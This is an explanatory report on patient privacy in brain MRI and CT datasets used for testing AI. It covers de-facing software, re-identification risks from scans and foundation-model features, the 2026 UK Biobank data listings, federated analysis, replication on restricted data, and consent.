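The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) reports no known successful attack using face recognition, although large numbers of head scans had been public for years. This suggests that such attacks are rare, but an attacker would have little reason to announce a success. The task group also warns against overreacting. Some archives have withdrawn head and neck images from unrestricted access, which makes research on cancers in that area harder.

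### What does removing the face cost?

De-facing software deletes the face from a scan or replaces it with another one. *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4* describes how a committee considered 11 methods and tested four on 183 scans from 61 people before ADNI adopted de-facing for its fourth phase. All four had small effects on ADNI's routine brain measurements. The committee recommended mri_reface, which substitutes an average face, mainly because it didn't alter the brain in any of the test images.

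*Fast refacing of MR images with a generative neural network* (2023) reports less favourable results for mri_reface. Of the methods compared, it left faces most similar to the originals and had the highest share of people who might still be identifiable. The study compared faces from the original and altered scans rather than matching altered scans to photographs, so it doesn't settle which method protects people best.

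De-facing can also fail more often in some groups. *Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts* found that one program did worse on the study's youngest cohort and another on its oldest. If the patients in a dataset are older than the healthy people, a model could use such failures as a new shortcut for telling the two groups apart. According to the study, skull-stripping is the safest option because it removes the whole face and preserved the brain well, but skull-stripped scans can't be used to test models that need the rest of the head.

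Most earlier research measured how de-facing affects brain-volume measurements in MRI. *Balancing privacy and performance* used 600 MRI and CT studies, including scans of brain tumours and emergency head CTs, and also tested models that interpret images or write reports. It found that the choice of de-facing method still mattered for these newer models. A hospital will usually give a model scans with the face intact, so a developer who tested it only on de-faced scans should repeat the test on some unaltered ones.

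### Can someone recognise a brain?

The brain's shape is distinctive, so a scan can still be told apart from other people's after the face is removed. Pernet and colleagues' panel rated 34 types of brain data and classed only unaltered MRI and CT scans as identifiable. Another 20 types, including skull-stripped scans, were distinctive enough to tell people apart but carried no obvious risk of revealing a name. The remaining 13 were low-risk on both counts. The panel was optimistic mainly because no large public database links brain scans to names. These are expert opinions about people without visible abnormalities, so they don't directly apply to patients with tumours or strokes.

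Sharing a foundation model's features instead of the scans can still expose patients. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, used features from five pretrained models to find each scan's closest match in the same dataset. With the riskiest model, the match came from the same person up to 99% of the time in MIRIAD and more than 90% in OASIS-2. The features also revealed sex, with balanced accuracies of 95.5% and 90.9%.

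MIRIAD is small, so the rate would probably be lower in a large hospital archive. An attacker would also need another, named scan of the same person. But the result shows that a hospital can't treat features as anonymous just because nobody can see a brain in them. The same technique could also help curators find patients who appear in two open datasets under different codes.

### What can an outside tester do?

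| Access model | Example | What a tester can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free download | OpenNeuro | Run any model, repeat the preprocessing and search for duplicates | Clinical records are often sparse, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Data use agreement | ADNI, OASIS-3 | Do the same after approval, within the terms of the contract | Protection depends on users keeping to the contract |
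| Secure research environment | UK Biobank's platform, Scotland's Brain Health Data | Bring a model to detailed patient records and take out the scores | The software may be limited, and staff may have to check every result |
| Analysis sent to the data | NeuroFLAME Vaults, ECNP repository | Run supported analyses across several sites | The tester usually can't inspect the scans or change the preprocessing |

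A secure environment suits testing a model better than training one. A tester needs to take out only a few summary figures, whereas a developer who trains a model there will want to take out its weights. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee warns that someone might be able to prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records (UK Biobank, 2026).

### The UK Biobank listings

The same report describes how data got out despite both contracts and a secure platform. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings and traced them to approved hospital projects. In two cases, someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account.

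The listings offered tables of de-identified records, not scans. UK Biobank doesn't release names, exact birth dates, hospitals of admission or rare occupations, and it knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. But UK Biobank's investigation relied heavily on information from third parties, some of which was hard to verify.

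The platform blocked direct downloads of participants' data, but researchers could still download files of their own results without anyone checking them first. UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April. It estimates that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is also buying an automated system.

Better checks won't recover the data that more than 4,000 projects downloaded to their own computers between 2012 and mid-2024. About 1,200 of those projects were still running in April 2026, and about 700 institutions whose agreements had ended hadn't confirmed that they had deleted the data. Some leaks also happened when researchers followed good scientific practice by publishing their code, as journals often require, and accidentally uploaded participants' data with it.

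Researchers who use UK Biobank's imaging data had objected to working only on its platform because it lacked tools for analysing images. About 200 institutions held exemptions that let them keep downloaded data. Ending those exemptions will make the data safer, but the platform will then need image-analysis tools.

Collins (2026) announced in *UKB-RAP* that the platform would reopen in phases from September, at first without any downloads of results. It did not reopen on schedule. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published on 13 November, an independent security company had approved the platform by 22 October, but permission from the government and the bodies that control health data was still pending. UK Biobank also stopped accepting new projects and aims to start again in late 2026, according to its guidance for applicants.

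### Sending the analysis to the data

In federated analysis, the tester sends a program to each hospital, which runs it on local patients' records and returns only summary results, so researchers never receive a copy of the records. Suppose a model correctly flags 40 of 50 patients with the condition at one hospital, 18 of 30 at a second and 9 of 10 at a third. From these counts, the tester can calculate an overall sensitivity of 67/90, or 74%, and see that the model does worst at the second hospital. An AUC for all the patients together is harder to obtain, because it requires comparing scores between patients at different hospitals.

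One practical difficulty is getting every hospital's computers and staff ready at the same time. In *Linking public and private neuroimaging data with decentralized analysis via NeuroFLAME Vaults*, Baker, Panta and colleagues (2026) address this with a system that keeps preprocessed datasets permanently available at each site. They used it to fit a form of linear regression to data on schizophrenia, substance use and brain development, and reproduced known findings. This shows the system works for standard statistics, but a large image model would put much heavier demands on each site's hardware.

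The European College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ECNP) repository covers 4,829 people from 21 cohorts, with 11 psychiatric diagnoses. Researchers analyse it through ViPAR, software that pools data virtually. In *Towards collaborative data science in mental health research*, Khuntia, Buciuman and colleagues (2025) used the repository to distinguish 498 people with schizophrenia from 498 matched healthy people. Balanced accuracy varied with the site and the brain atlas, reaching 71% at best. The repository provides grey-matter volumes for brain regions, so researchers can use it to test models that take those measurements, but not networks that need the whole scan.

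Federated systems also keep the test scans hidden from developers, as the FOMO25 challenge did. But summary results can still leak information about patients, especially when the groups are small, so someone has to check them too.

### Do restricted data still allow replication?

A second team can repeat a test on restricted data if it can get access to the same version and the original team shares its code. This is slower than downloading an open dataset, but the repeat test can still be independent. It is much less independent if the data holder has to run the analysis, or if every team has to use the same preprocessed files. If the teams share preprocessed files, the repeat test will reproduce any error in them.

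Even two approved teams may struggle to rebuild the same test set. UK Biobank can give a participant different codes in different projects, so a list of test participants from one project may not identify the same people in another. Its guidance also tells researchers to round or suppress very small counts in published results, so a tester who finds that a model missed 3 of 14 patients in one group might not be able to publish the exact number missed.

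Replication also depends on the data staying available. While UK Biobank's platform was closed, nobody could use it to check a published result. ADNI remains available, but it has posted a notice that its repository is being reviewed under US administration directives. The notice doesn't specify what might change or when. This is another reason to name the exact release in any published test.

Data holders could store the final model, code and list of test patients inside the secure environment, then let an approved second team rerun the test and try different preprocessing. This would allow an independent check of the results without releasing any patient's record.

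### Asking patients

Most research volunteers seem willing to share their data when asked. Addis, Glube and colleagues (2026), in *Open sharing of data at a Canadian neuroscience institute*, examined 33 studies with optional data sharing at Baycrest, a research institute in a geriatric hospital. More than 98% of the 2,912 participants agreed to unspecified future use. They had already volunteered for research, though, so the figure may not apply to ordinary patients.

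Large archives of routine hospital scans often rely on a waiver of consent instead. In the United States, an ethics board can grant one if the research poses minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and meets certain other conditions. Nobody asks the patients, so there is no refusal rate to compare with Baycrest's. Whether the risk is minimal depends on how hard it is to re-identify someone, which can change after the archive is released.

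A waiver of consent is useful for testing AI because it lets researchers include people who have died, can't be reached or are too ill to decide, and a model may perform differently on them. If 98% of those who can answer agree, refusals would barely affect a test, but leaving out everyone who couldn't answer might make the test much too easy.

Volunteers who know they are in a dataset can also withdraw. UK Biobank sent emails or letters about the listings to roughly 425,000 participants, and 158 had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May. Withdrawal can prevent new uses of a person's data, but it can't erase a copy that a former project failed to delete.
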